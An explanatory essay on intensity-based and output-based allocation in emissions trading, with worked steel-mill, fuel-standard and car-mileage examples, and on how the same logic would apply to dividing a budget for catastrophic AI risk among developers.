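# Intensity-based allocation and the growth in total output it can subsidize, from carbon markets to AI risk

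## What does it mean to allocate by intensity instead of by total?

Under emissions trading, a government requires each firm to hold a permit, called an allowance, for every tonne of greenhouse gas it emits, and lets firms buy and sell these permits. A firm that can cut its emissions cheaply does so and sells its spare allowances to a firm for which cutting is expensive.

In their carbon markets, the European Union and California set in advance the total emissions allowed from all regulated firms. China limits how much a power plant may emit per megawatt-hour, so total emissions depend on how much electricity the plants generate. The International Energy Agency drew this contrast in *The Role of China's ETS in Power Sector Decarbonisation*, written shortly before China's emissions trading system (ETS) began operating in 2021. Most Canadian provinces also limit emissions per unit of production,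 according to the Government of Canada's *Industrial carbon pricing in Canada*.

The same choice arises for any harm that a government tolerates in limited amounts. Some researchers now speak of a budget for the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence, and whoever sets that budget has to decide how to divide it.

Behind the choice lies an identity:

total emissions = output × intensity

Output is whatever quantity the rule counts, such as tonnes of steel or megawatt-hours, and intensity is emissions divided by output. Total emissions therefore equal intensity times output, so a limit on intensity alone allows total emissions to rise as output grows.

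| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (tonnes of steel) | 1,000 | 1,500 | +50% |
| Intensity (tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel) | 2.0 | 1.6 | −20% |
| Total emissions (tonnes of CO2) | 2,000 | 2,400 | +20% |

The mill's emissions per unit of output fell by 20 percent, but its total emissions rose by 20 percent because its output grew by 50 percent. A 20 percent fall in intensity offsets output growth of up to 25 percent (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25).

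The same arithmetic applies to a country. China has pledged to cut its CO2 emissions per unit of GDP by more than 65 percent from the 2005 level by 2030. A cut of exactly 65 percent would still leave total emissions above their 2005 level if the economy had grown to more than 2.86 times its 2005 size (1 ÷ 0.35). China also aims for its total emissions to peak before 2030, which is partly why the IEA advised the government to move its carbon market to a fixed cap.

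### Six terms and one steel mill

A single steel mill can illustrate the terms used in carbon markets. In its first year, the mill makes 1,000 tonnes of steel and emits 2,000 tonnes of CO2.

| Term | Meaning | At the mill |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance | Permission to emit one tonne | The mill emits 2,000 tonnes, so it needs 2,000 allowances. |
| Absolute cap | A limit on the total quantity of allowances, whatever output turns out to be | The government issues 50,000 allowances for the whole steel industry, and still 50,000 if the industry doubles its production. |
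| Fixed allocation | Free allowances that do not depend on what the firm does now | The mill gets 1,800 a year on the strength of its past emissions, whether it now makes 500 tonnes of steel or 1,500. |
| Benchmark | The intensity at which a regulator hands out allowances per unit of output | 1.8 allowances per tonne of steel. |
| Output-based allocation | Free allowances equal to current output times a benchmark | 1,000 × 1.8 = 1,800 allowances; at 1,500 tonnes of steel, 2,700. |
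| Tradable performance standard | Output-based allocation with trading and no absolute cap | The mill buys the 200 allowances it lacks from a cleaner mill, and the industry's total is 1.8 times however much steel it makes. |

Under grandparenting, a regulator gives each firm a fixed allocation based on its own past emissions. The International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP) explains that this is an easy way to start a market, because the regulator needs only past emissions data. However, the firms that polluted most get the most allowances. Under a benchmark, every mill gets the same number of allowances per tonne of steel, regardless of its own past emissions, which benefits cleaner mills. This requires data on production as well as emissions.

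The European Commission applies one benchmark per product, whatever fuel or technology a plant uses. Each benchmark reflects the average intensity of the most efficient 10 percent of installations in the sector, according to the Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*.

ICAP describes regulators multiplying the benchmark by either historical or recent production. With historical production, the mill gets the same number of allowances however much it makes now, which is fixed allocation with a fairer starting point. With recent production, its allowances grow with each tonne of steel it makes. Branger and Sato (2015) reserve the name output-based allocation for the version that uses actual output, and say it avoids giving firms surplus allowances for steel they no longer make and reduces their incentive to move production abroad. Output-based allocation also subsidizes each extra tonne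 a firm makes.

A government can allocate allowances by output and still cap the total. It could promise 1.8 allowances per tonne of steel but issue no more than 50,000, by scaling down every firm's share when the claims add up to more. A tradable performance standard doesn't scale down firms' shares. The IEA calls China's version "output- and rate-based", and states that total emissions under it depend on production and on the benchmarks.

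### How production sets a facility's limit

Canada's federal system does not hand out an allowance for every tonne. The government sets a limit for each facility and settles only the difference. Under the Government of Canada's *Output-Based Pricing System Regulations* (2019), the general formula for one industrial activity is:

limit = production × (standard − standard × tightening rate × (year − 2022))

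The standard is the same thing as a benchmark. Each year, the tightening rate lowers it by 2 percent of its original value for most activities and by 1 percent or nothing for the rest.

Suppose the mill's standard is 1.8 and tightens by 2 percent a year. In 2022 its limit is 1,000 × 1.8 = 1,800 tonnes. By 2026 the standard has fallen to 1.8 − (1.8 × 0.02 × 4) = 1.656, and the limit to 1,656 tonnes. The mill still emits 2,000 tonnes, so its owner has to cover the extra 344. According to ICAP, the owner can pay the government a charge at the national carbon price, hand in surplus credits from other facilities or earlier years, or hand in eligible offset credits. If the owner had rebuilt the furnace and cut emissions to 1,500 tonnes, the government would have issued 156 credits to sell or keep.

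Suppose the carbon price is $100 a tonne. The unreformed mill pays $34,400 in 2026, where a charge on all its emissions would come to $200,000. The lower bill is what attracts industry. The Ecofiscal Commission's *Explaining Output-Based Allocations (OBAs)* (2017), a Canadian economists' guide to the system, explains that firms pay the carbon price only on emissions that their credits do not cover. The mill loses most of its incentive to make less steel, but it has the same incentive to clean up, because each tonne of CO2 it avoids at a given level of production still saves the full $100.

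Paying for 344 tonnes of emissions is equivalent to needing 2,000 allowances and receiving 1,656 of them for free. ICAP makes this comparison for British Columbia's system, which also issues credits for emissions below a limit.

The regulations also cover activities without a published standard. They usually use 80 percent of the facility's own emissions per unit of production in 2017 to 2019. For a new activity with no record to average, they use projections from engineering estimates.

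### From tonnes to probabilities

A regulator who wanted to ration catastrophic AI risk would set nearly every benchmark from estimates of that last sort, because no AI catastrophe has happened, so there is no record to average. The other concepts carry over fairly directly. A risk budget is the total probability of catastrophe that a society or regulator is willing to accept over a period. An allowance is permission to impose one unit of risk. Risk intensity is the estimated catastrophic risk per unit of some AI output, for instance per unit of computing power or per user.

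Probabilities do not add up the way tonnes do, since two separate 60 percent chances of disaster do not make a 120 percent chance. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of competing AI labs, instead uses hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. Hazards add across months and across labs. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. When risk is measured in hazard, total risk still equals output times risk intensity.

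Gan's model also comes closest in the AI literature to a worked-out risk intensity. One part of the hazard accrues per month that a model of a given capability is in use, and the other accrues per unit of capability gained when a lab trains a stronger model. Gan fits both rates to an illustrative scenario and does not offer them as estimates of real danger, and the model does not allocate risk to anyone.

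Aviation has had an official risk intensity for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure as a model of a publicly set tolerance. The limit does not cap how many hours airlines may fly. A fleet that flies 100 million hours a year exactly at the limit should expect one catastrophe a decade, and one that flies 200 million hours should expect two. That seems tolerable for airlines, where each crash is terrible but bounded and investigators learn from it, but much less so for an event that can happen only once.

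Suppose nonetheless that a regulator divides an AI risk budget by performance. The budget is a hazard of 3 percent a year, divided into 300 allowances of one hundredth of a percentage point each. Developer A uses 100 units of computing power at a risk intensity of 1, so it imposes 100 units of risk. Developer B uses 50 units of computing power at an intensity of 3, so it imposes 150. If the regulator grandparented the budget, allocating it in proportion to past risk, B would get 180 of the 300 allowances because it had imposed more risk. With a benchmark of 2 allowances per unit of computing power, A gets 200 and B gets 100. B then has to buy 50 allowances from A or reduce its risk, and A can earn money because of its lower intensity. The benchmark is a good way to reward low risk per unit of computing power.

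But the allowances added up to 300 only because the regulator chose the benchmark to fit that year's computing power. If A doubles its computing power the next year, the same formula gives it 400 allowances, and the two companies together hold 500, which exceeds the budget of 300.

### How far anyone has proposed this

Campos and colleagues treat a quantified risk tolerance as a budget. Developers may take on risk up to the limit and divide it among the capabilities they want to build. A company focused on coding might allot more of its budget to AI-enabled cyberattack scenarios. In their hypothetical example, the tolerance is a less than 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

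The framework divides a budget within one developer but has no rule for dividing one between developers. This is a gap because Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems. They would prefer regulators to set it through a democratic process, but want each developer to set its own until that happens. If ten developers each adopted a limit of 1 percent a year, and their risks were independent, society would face a total risk of about 9.6 percent a year, which none of them had chosen.

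*CENTRY* (2026), a statistical framework for tracking AI risk over time, also starts from a total budget and splits it among the datasets, hardware and models that make up a single system.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is probably the closest anyone has come to rationing risk across companies. In its preferred long-run option, outside assessors estimate the existential risk each company poses, and the government sets a ceiling on it, for example less than 1 percent per month. The ceiling does not rise with a company's computing power or number of users, so in carbon-market terms it is much closer to fixed allocation than to a benchmark.

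However, it does not quite fix the total. The group's example accepts a 40 percent chance of AI takeover, or an accumulated hazard of 0.51, which three companies at 1 percent a month would use up in 17 months. If five companies each stayed within their ceiling for the same 17 months, the probability of takeover would be about 57 percent.

Other recent proposals limit different quantities. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would allot computing operations. The AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement, as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes it, would cap the production of computing hardware and robots and let companies trade the permits. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from the Basel III rules, which require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. He multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy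 and its reach, and asks for heavier safeguards as the product grows. A company would therefore take on more obligations as it scaled up, whereas output-based allocation would give it a larger allocation.

Searches of 2025 and 2026 preprints found no proposal to allocate catastrophic AI risk by intensity, whether per unit of compute, per user or per level of capability. One may have appeared in a forum post or newspaper column.

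The lack of numerical risk estimates may be part of the reason. A regulator can calculate a steel mill's emissions from the fuel it burns, but catastrophic risk is for now a matter of judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that no AI company expressed its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) aims to derive limits that can be compared directly between companies, using expected harm as the measure for misuse. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to find their systems safe, and notes that an existing outside assessment by METR, which tests frontier models, contains no quantitative estimate of risk.

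## How does an allowance tied to output pay a firm to produce more?

With a benchmark of 1.8 and a carbon price of $100, the owner of the steel mill collects $180 in allowances for each tonne of steel, on top of what the customer pays. If the mill makes one tonne less, the owner loses both the sale and the $180. Economists call this payment an implicit output subsidy. It equals the allowance price times the benchmark and never appears in a government budget.

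### The firm's two decisions

A firm in a carbon market decides how much to make and how cleanly to make it. Write q for its output, e for its intensity and c(e) for the cost of making one unit at that intensity, which rises as e falls. Let p be the price of the product, t the allowance price and s the benchmark. The firm pays only for the gap between e and s:

profit = pq − c(e)q − t(e − s)q

If e is below s, the last term becomes income.

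Suppose the firm lowers its intensity a little and keeps output the same. It saves t for each tonne it avoids, but its production costs go up. It should keep lowering its intensity until the last tonne costs t to avoid, which is where −c′(e) = t. The benchmark s doesn't affect this choice, because the firm receives s × q allowances whatever its intensity.

The benchmark does matter for output. One more unit brings in p, costs c(e) to make, uses up e allowances and earns s new ones. Competing firms expand until the extra unit no longer pays, which happens when

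p = c(e) + te − ts

Under a fixed allocation of A allowances, profit is pq − c(e)q − t(eq − A). The condition for intensity is the same as before. But the allocation is worth tA however much the firm produces, so the price settles at p = c(e) + te. The firm counts te as a cost even if it got every allowance for free, because it can't sell the allowances it uses.

The two prices differ by ts, the implicit output subsidy. *China's Nationwide CO2 Emissions Trading System* (Goulder, Long and colleagues, 2025) derives the same term in a model of a tradable performance standard.

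### One industry under two rules

In a hypothetical industry, many small firms make the same product. At a price of P dollars, buyers want 200 − P units. Making a unit costs $100 and emits one tonne. For another $5 per unit, a firm can cut its emissions intensity to 0.8 tonnes per unit. Allowances cost $50 per tonne.

| | No policy | Fixed allocation | Benchmark of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
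| Production cost per unit | $100 | $105 | $105 |
| Allowances used per unit, at $50 each | – | $40 | $40 |
| Allowances earned per extra unit, at $50 each | – | $0 | $40 |
| Product price | $100 | $145 | $105 |
| Output | 100 | 55 | 95 |
| Total emissions (tonnes) | 100 | 44 | 76 |

Under either rule, cleaning up saves a firm 0.2 tonnes per unit, worth $10, and costs $5. So every firm cleans up.

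The difference is in output. With a fixed allocation, emissions fall by 56 tonnes. Cleaner production saves 20 of them (100 units × 0.2), and making 45 fewer units at 0.8 tonnes each saves the other 36. With the benchmark, cleaner production still saves 20 tonnes, but firms make only 5 fewer units, which saves another 4. Output falls by those 5 units only because the cleaner process costs $5 more, since buyers pay nothing for the emissions that remain.

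Industries understandably like output-based allocation. Under the fixed allocation, buyers pay $40 per unit more than the product costs to make. The owners would keep that $2,200 if the government gave them the 44 allowances for free, and the government would collect it if it auctioned them. *Updating the Allocation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Permits* (Fowlie 2010) calls output-based allocation "something of a Goldilocks solution" in American climate politics. Industry opposed paying for every allowance, and giving them all away as a lump sum would probably have overcompensated it.

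The subsidy's effect depends on how buyers respond to prices. If they wanted 100 units at any price, output would be 100 and emissions 80 tonnes under both rules, and the $40 would only be a transfer between buyers and allowance holders. The more easily buyers can switch to something else, the more abatement the subsidy prevents. Switching usually gets easier with time, so the lost abatement tends to grow.

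### Fixing the rate, the price or the total

So far the allowance price has been $50 whatever the industry does. Whether it stays there depends on what the regulator holds constant. Fischer (2001), in *Rebating Environmental Policy Revenues*, compared three schemes that each combine a charge on emissions with a subsidy to output:

- A tradable performance standard fixes the average intensity, and the market determines the allowance price and total emissions.
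- A rebated emissions tax fixes the price. The government returns the revenue to firms in proportion to their output, as Sweden has done since 1992 with its charge on nitrogen oxides from large boilers.
- Output-based allocation under an absolute cap fixes the total. Each firm's share of the allowances equals its share of the industry's output.

To compare them in the example, firms must be able to cut intensity below 0.8. Suppose that cutting intensity by a fraction x adds 125x² dollars to the cost of a unit. A cut of one fifth still costs $5, and a cut of two fifths costs $20. At an allowance price of $50, a cut of one fifth is the most profitable, so the earlier figures still hold.

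| Scheme | Intensity | Emissions price | Output | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance standard of 0.8 | 0.80 | $50 | 95 | 76 |
| Tax of $50, rebated by output | 0.80 | $50 | 95 | 76 |
| Cap of 44, allocated by output | 0.57 | $107 | 77 | 44 |
| Cap of 44, fixed allocation | 0.80 | $50 | 55 | 44 |

The standard and the rebated tax lead to the same result, as would an output-allocated cap of 76. Under each scheme, the subsidy cancels the charge on the remaining emissions, so the product sells for what it costs to make.

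The schemes produce different results when the regulator limits emissions to 44 tonnes. At $50 an allowance, firms would want to make 95 units and emit 76 tonnes, but there are only 44 allowances, so they bid up the price. Under a fixed allocation, a higher price would discourage production. Here it also raises the value of the allowances a firm receives for each unit it makes, so almost all of the adjustment has to come from cleaner production. The price settles at about $107, where firms have cut intensity to 0.57 at a cost of $23 per unit.

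Output-based allocation still meets the cap, but at a higher cost. Under the fixed allocation, the 56-tonne reduction leaves buyers, owners and the government a combined $1,288 worse off, before counting any benefit from lower emissions. Under output-based allocation, the same reduction costs them about $2,034, or 58 percent more, because firms make expensive cuts in intensity while buyers pass up cheap ways to use less.

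A regulator could also reach 44 tonnes without a cap by tightening the performance standard to 0.57. Output, prices and costs would match those under the capped scheme. But as Fischer points out, the regulator would have to forecast how much the industry will produce, including the extra output that the subsidy causes.

Suppose the forecast is wrong and buyers want 20 more units at every price. Under the standard of 0.8, output rises from 95 to 115 and emissions from 76 to 92 tonnes. The allowance price stays at $50, since the standard asks no more of each unit than before. With the output-allocated cap of 44, the allowance price rises from $107 to about $126, output rises from 77 to 88, and emissions stay at 44. (How far output must grow before the uncapped total exceeds its level without any policy depends on the size of the cut in intensity.)

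A regulator who knows that a standard subsidizes output might still keep one for political reasons, and Fischer works out how strict it should be. If a tonne of emissions does $50 of harm, a tax of $50 is ideal, and it leads firms to choose an intensity of 0.8. A standard of 0.8 is too lax because buyers don't pay for the remaining emissions. By Fischer's formula, the best standard in the example is about 0.67, which raises the allowance price to about $82 and leaves 58 tonnes of emissions.

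### When a floating total helps

A total that moves with output can be useful when demand is uncertain. Meunier, Montero and Ponssard (2016), in *Output-based allocations in pollution markets with uncertainty and self-selection*, consider a regulator who has to choose the number of allowances before knowing how strong demand will be. In a boom, a fixed total makes allowances scarce, and their price can rise above the harm done by a tonne of emissions. Firms then spend too much on avoiding emissions. In a slump, the price can fall below that harm, and firms spend too little.

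Meunier and colleagues model a regulator that auctions a fixed number of allowances and adds a few for each unit of output. They prove that a small output-based share raises welfare whenever allowance prices and output tend to be high at the same time, because the additional allowances arrive mostly in booms, when they are most useful. If the regulator could predict demand perfectly, the share would bring no such gain, only the subsidy's distortion.

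Under this argument, extra emissions in a boom are acceptable because each tonne does a known and limited amount of harm. The flexibility to emit more is worth less when harm rises more steeply with total emissions. It would be a drawback for a regulator with an emissions budget that must not be exceeded.

### Who counts as a producer

A subsidy per unit also makes it profitable to get more units counted. When the United States phased lead out of gasoline in the 1980s, it set an average lead content per leaded gallon and let refiners trade credits. Firms had a reason to add a little lead to unleaded gasoline, because only leaded gasoline could generate credits. Some firms diluted leaded gasoline with alcohol. Fischer reports that about 600 alcohol blenders had joined the program by the end of 1985, though officials had designed it for fewer than 200 refineries.

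Under a performance standard, entrants that emit nothing weaken the limit on everyone else. Suppose they bring 25 units into the example industry's scheme, where average emissions must not exceed 0.8 tonnes per unit. The existing firms can then go back to making 100 units with 100 tonnes of emissions, because 100 tonnes over 125 units is 0.8. The allowance price falls to zero and no firm cuts its emissions. Under an output-allocated cap, the entrants would take some of the allowances, which would shrink the subsidy, but the total number of allowances would stay the same.

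Firms with high emissions have the opposite incentive and try to stay out. Sweden's nitrogen oxide charge initially applied to boilers producing more than 50 gigawatt-hours a year, and several plants held output at 48 or 49. Firms also care how the regulator groups products. A dirty producer wants a narrow category with its own lenient benchmark, while a clean producer wants to share a category with dirty ones so that it can sell them its spare allowances.

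All of these results assume many small firms. *Output-Based Allocation of Environmental Policy Revenues and Imperfect Competition* (Fischer 2002) examines industries with a few large ones. Suppose a firm makes 40 percent of an industry's output, and the regulator divides a fixed pool of allowances in proportion to output. If the firm makes another unit and its rivals' output stays the same, its share of the pool rises, but every unit earns fewer allowances because total output is higher. The firm gains only 60 percent of the average allocation per unit, so its subsidy is smaller than a small firm's.

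Under a rebated tax, the same firm has a weaker incentive to clean up, because each tonne it avoids saves it the tax but also shrinks the revenue, 40 percent of which it would have got back. A benchmark that the regulator sets in advance avoids both problems, unless the firm expects its own performance to influence the next benchmark.

### What the subsidy costs everyone else under a cap

Many carbon markets cover several industries and give output-based allocations only to some of them. Fowlie models one such industry that is too small to affect the allowance price in the larger capped market. Output-based allocation makes the industry produce and emit more. Since the cap is binding, other emitters under it must emit less.

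In the example industry, the benchmark leads to 40 more units and 32 more tonnes of emissions than the fixed allocation. Other firms have to avoid those 32 tonnes at $50 each, which costs $1,600. The extra units cost $105 each to make and buyers value them at $125 on average, a gain of $800. Overall, society loses $800. Fowlie's formula implies that this loss grows with the square of the subsidy per unit, so a subsidy half as large would cause a quarter of the loss.

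The allowance price rises when a large sector gets the subsidy. Fischer and Fox, in *On the Scope for Output-Based Rebating in Climate Policy*, simulated a cap that would cut US emissions to 20 percent below their 2004 level. With every allowance auctioned, the price was $33.16 a tonne. Output-based allocation to heavy industry, such as steel, cement and chemicals, raised it only to $34.26. Extending that allocation to the electricity sector as well raised the price to $43.91.

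Electricity supplied about 70 percent of all emissions reductions in the auction case. With the subsidy, electricity prices rose by less than 4 percent instead of 23 percent, and output fell by about 5 percent instead of 10 percent. Transport and households then had to cut emissions more to keep the country within its cap.

### Why existing taxes change the comparison

If carbon pricing were the only thing distorting prices, an output subsidy would just waste money, but governments also tax wages. If the tax is 40 percent, an hour of work that is worth $50 to an employer leaves the worker with $30, and some people turn down work that would have been worth doing. A carbon price makes goods more expensive, so the $30 buys less and people turn down a bit more work. Economists call this added loss the tax-interaction effect. An output subsidy reduces it by keeping prices down.

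Fischer and Fox's main addition to the simpler analysis is a condition under which an output subsidy raises welfare. In their model, it does so as long as it is no larger than the tax interaction it avoids plus the harm from emissions that would otherwise have moved to unregulated producers. They assumed a 40 percent wage tax in rich countries and compared six ways of allocating the American cap. Their welfare figures leave out the value of lower emissions.

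| Who gets output-based allocation | Welfare change if the rest is auctioned to cut wage taxes | Welfare change if the rest is a fixed allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −0.160% | −0.325% |
| Heavy industry | −0.125% | −0.269% |
| Heavy industry and electricity | −0.179% | −0.286% |

Auctioning allowances and using the money to cut wage taxes makes the biggest difference, roughly halving the cost of the policy. If the government won't do that, giving electricity producers an output subsidy is better than giving everyone a fixed allocation, because cheap electricity protects real wages. But when the government is willing to cut wage taxes, the subsidy uses up revenue that would have done more good as a tax cut.

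The subsidy to heavy industry helps in both columns, partly because foreign competitors pay no carbon price in the simulation. When Fischer and Fox instead required every scheme to reach the same global emissions, even the version that included electricity did slightly better than a full auction. The model covers adjustments over three to five years and has no technological change, so it can't show what happens as buyers find substitutes over a longer period.

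How a government divides allowances between industries also matters. Fischer and Fox (2005), in *Output-Based Allocation of Emissions Permits for Mitigating Tax and Trade Interactions*, found that output-based allocation performed nearly as well as auctioning with tax cuts when each industry's pool reflected its value added (its contribution to the economy). Pools based on past emissions cost more because they subsidized the most polluting industries the most.

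*China's Unconventional Nationwide CO₂ Emissions Trading System* (Goulder, Long and colleagues, 2019) estimated that a tradable performance standard would cost about 47 percent more than cap-and-trade in its central case. The 2025 model by Goulder and colleagues includes China's existing taxes on output, which remove almost all of the cost difference between the two policies in the early years.

The difference returns as the standard gets stricter. Lower benchmarks alone would shrink the subsidy, but the allowance price rises enough to make the subsidy more distorting, and the tax benefit no longer makes up for it. Auctioned allowances carry no output subsidy, and in the simulations, auctioning part of the allowances reduced the cost of the Chinese system by 29 to 43 percent, depending on how the government used the revenue.

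## When does the total rise although each unit gets cleaner?

An output subsidy does not by itself push emissions above what they would have been without a policy. In the example industry, emissions were 100 tonnes without a policy and 76 tonnes under the benchmark of 0.8.

In Fischer's model of a tradable performance standard, firms are identical, demand doesn't shift, and nobody outside the industry buys credits. Every firm therefore ends up exactly at the standard, and the product sells for what it costs to make. A binding standard raises that cost, because firms would already be using the cleaner method if it were cheaper. The price goes up, buyers take fewer units, and each unit emits less, so total emissions fall. They fall however sensitive buyers are to prices, since a higher price never leads buyers to buy more.

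The total can rise when one of those assumptions fails, because firms make products of different intensity, demand grows, or firms trade credits with buyers outside the group. A shift between products or a sale of credits can lead to rebound, because the rule itself causes the extra output. Demand would have grown anyway, so in that case the fair comparison is with what emissions would have been at the higher demand without the rule.

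### Two products under one standard

Suppose an industry makes 100 units of a product with an intensity of 1 tonne per unit and 50 units of a cleaner product with an intensity of 0.8. It emits 140 tonnes, an average of 0.933 per unit. The regulator sets a single standard of 0.9, and neither product's intensity can change.

For each dirty unit, the maker needs 1 allowance and receives 0.9, so it has to buy 0.1. For each clean unit, the maker needs 0.8 and receives 0.9, so it can sell 0.1. The standard therefore in effect taxes the dirty product and subsidizes the clean one by the same amount per unit.

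The industry meets a standard of 0.9 tonnes per unit only when it makes as many clean units as dirty ones. It can make fewer dirty units, more clean ones, or both, depending on how strongly each product's output responds to a dollar of tax or subsidy. If the clean product responds ten times as strongly, firms drop 4.5 dirty units and add 45.5 clean ones. They then make 95.5 of each, and emissions rise from 140 to 172 tonnes. If both products respond equally, firms make 75 of each and emissions fall to 135 tonnes.

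| Standard | Clean product's response, relative to the dirty one's | Dirty output | Clean output | Total output | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 50 | 150 | 140 |
| 0.90 | 10 times | 95.5 | 95.5 | 190.9 | 172 |
| 0.90 | Equal | 75 | 75 | 150 | 135 |
| 0.92 | Equal | 92.3 | 61.5 | 153.8 | 141.5 |
| 0.85 | Equal | 25 | 75 | 100 | 85 |

No single unit got cleaner here. The average fell because the industry added clean units, and those units still emit.

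Each dirty unit that firms drop saves 1 tonne, and each clean unit they add costs 0.8. So emissions rise if firms add more than 1.25 clean units for every dirty one they drop. When the two products' outputs respond independently and in a straight line, the general condition for a rise is:

(clean response ÷ dirty response) × (standard − clean intensity) ÷ (dirty intensity − standard) × (clean intensity ÷ dirty intensity) > 1

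The middle term is the ratio of the subsidy to the tax, and it explains the table's row for 0.92. Under that looser standard, a clean unit earns a surplus of 0.12 allowances and a dirty unit falls short by 0.08. The subsidy is therefore one and a half times the tax, and emissions rise slightly even though both products respond equally. The last term is zero for a product that emits nothing, so expanding that product can't raise total emissions above what they would be without a rule.

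### A fuel standard that can raise emissions

In January 2007, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger of California ordered a low carbon fuel standard, which limits the average carbon emissions per unit of energy in the fuel that producers sell. John McCain and Barack Obama, then both senators, called for a national version. Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) analyzed the economics of such standards in *Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?*

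They model competitive firms that make a high-carbon fuel, such as gasoline, and a low-carbon fuel, such as ethanol. For each fuel, the price settles at

p = MC + t(e − s)

where MC is the cost of making one more unit, t the price of a tonne of carbon, e the fuel's intensity and s the standard. This is the earlier pricing rule, with its output subsidy of ts, applied to two products at once. Gasoline's intensity is above the standard, so t(e − s) is a tax. For ethanol it is negative, which makes it a subsidy.

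Holland and colleagues prove that such a standard can't be efficient as long as the cleaner fuel emits anything. A tonne of carbon does the same harm whether it comes from ethanol or gasoline, but the standard rewards ethanol and penalizes gasoline. They also show (Proposition 2) that the standard may raise or lower both emissions and total energy production. Because it lowers emissions per unit of energy, emissions can rise only if energy production rises too.

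They prove it with two numerical examples in which the fuels are perfect substitutes, gasoline has an intensity of 1, and ethanol has an intensity of 0.75. The first example holds the standard at 0.875, halfway between the two intensities, and varies how fast the cost of gasoline rises as firms make more of it. In the second, the costs of both fuels rise equally fast, and the standard varies.

| | Gasoline | Ethanol | Total energy | Emissions |
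|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gasoline costs rise twice as fast as ethanol costs** | | | | |
| No standard | 24.2 | 8.4 | 32.6 | 30.5 |
| Standard of 0.875 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 37.5 | 32.8 |
| **Gasoline costs rise half as fast** | | | | |
| No standard | 90.4 | 5.2 | 95.7 | 94.3 |
| Standard of 0.875 | 35.3 | 35.3 | 70.6 | 61.8 |
| **Both rise equally fast** | | | | |
| No standard | 47.3 | 7.3 | 54.5 | 52.7 |
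| Standard of 0.9 | 35.8 | 23.9 | 59.6 | 53.7 |
| Standard of 0.875 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 54.5 | 47.7 |

When the marginal cost of gasoline rises steeply with output, gasoline producers cut output by a little over a fifth in response to the standard's tax on them, while ethanol producers more than double theirs. Emissions rise by about 8 percent. When the marginal cost of gasoline is flat, gasoline producers cut output sharply, and emissions fall by about a third.

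In the second proof, a mild standard raises emissions by 2 percent and a slightly stricter one cuts them by 9 percent. A regulator who starts with a mild standard and plans to tighten it later could therefore raise emissions at first. Holland and colleagues also give an example in which the best available standard is too loose to have any effect.

Market power doesn't change Proposition 2, but it can make the total more or less likely to rise if one fuel's producers have more market power than the other's.

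### How likely a rise is

To see whether this would matter in practice, Holland and colleagues simulated a national standard for the American fuel market of 2005, when drivers used 117 billion gallons at $2.27 each. They varied the elasticities, the percentages by which supply and demand change when the price changes by 1 percent. The costs in this table are what buyers and producers lose per tonne of avoided emissions, before counting the climate benefit. The last column shows an efficient trading system that cuts emissions by the same amount.

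| Scenario | Emissions when intensity falls 1% | Emissions when intensity falls 10% | Cost per tonne at 10% | Same cut under efficient trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and demand all least responsive | −1% | −25% | $2,272 | $868 |
| Supply and demand all most responsive | −1% | −20% | $307 | $60 |
| Ethanol supply responsive, gasoline supply not | +0.1% | −12% | $723 | $69 |
| Gasoline supply responsive, ethanol supply not | −3% | −45% | $836 | $388 |
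| Advanced ethanol with an intensity of 0.2 | −1% | −11% | $161 | $49 |

Emissions rose in only one simulation, by 0.1 percent. That simulation combined the mildest standard with the most responsive ethanol supply and the least responsive gasoline supply. Holland and colleagues conclude that a fuel standard is unlikely to raise emissions.

The 45 percent cut is less impressive than it looks, because ethanol became much more expensive as producers expanded and the industry met the standard largely by making less gasoline. The price of fuel rose from $2.27 to $11.61 a gallon and drivers used almost 40 percent less of it, so few governments would keep such a policy for long.

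The stronger finding is that the standard cost at least twice as much per tonne as efficient trading in every scenario, and ten times as much in one. The standard encourages firms to sell more ethanol to lower their average intensity, when it would be cheaper for drivers to use less fuel. A 10 percent cut in intensity would require ethanol's share of fuel to grow from about 2 percent to about 40 percent in the first two scenarios.

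The simulations cover fairly short-term adjustments, and Holland and colleagues say the literature has little credible evidence on how supply responds. Given more time, producers of a clean fuel can build more plants, which makes it easier for total emissions to rise.

They are also unsure how clean ethanol is. Some estimates put its emissions above gasoline's, and one study they cite puts advanced ethanol's intensity at 1.5 after counting the carbon released when farmers convert land to grow it. If these estimates are right, the standard subsidizes the dirtier fuel. In the two-product example with equal responses, suppose the product treated as clean has a true intensity of 1.1 instead of 0.8. The regulator would calculate that emissions fall from 140 tonnes to 135, but they would actually rise from 155 to 157.5.

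An older study of cars came closer to finding a rise in the total. In 1975 Congress created fuel economy standards that set a minimum average mileage for the cars each manufacturer sells. Kwoka (1980), in *Behavior of an Auto Firm Under the Fuel Economy Constraint*, studied a manufacturer that meets the standard partly by changing its prices. It can charge more for large cars and less for small ones until it sells enough small cars to bring up the average.

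In Kwoka's example, large cars get 15 miles per gallon and small ones get 25, and the government requires an average of 20.

| | Before the standard | After |
|---|---|---|
| Large cars sold | 3,267 | 2,548 |
| Small cars sold | 3,132 | 4,246 |
| All cars sold | 6,399 | 6,794 |
| Fuel used (gallons a year) | 3,431,000 | 3,397,000 |

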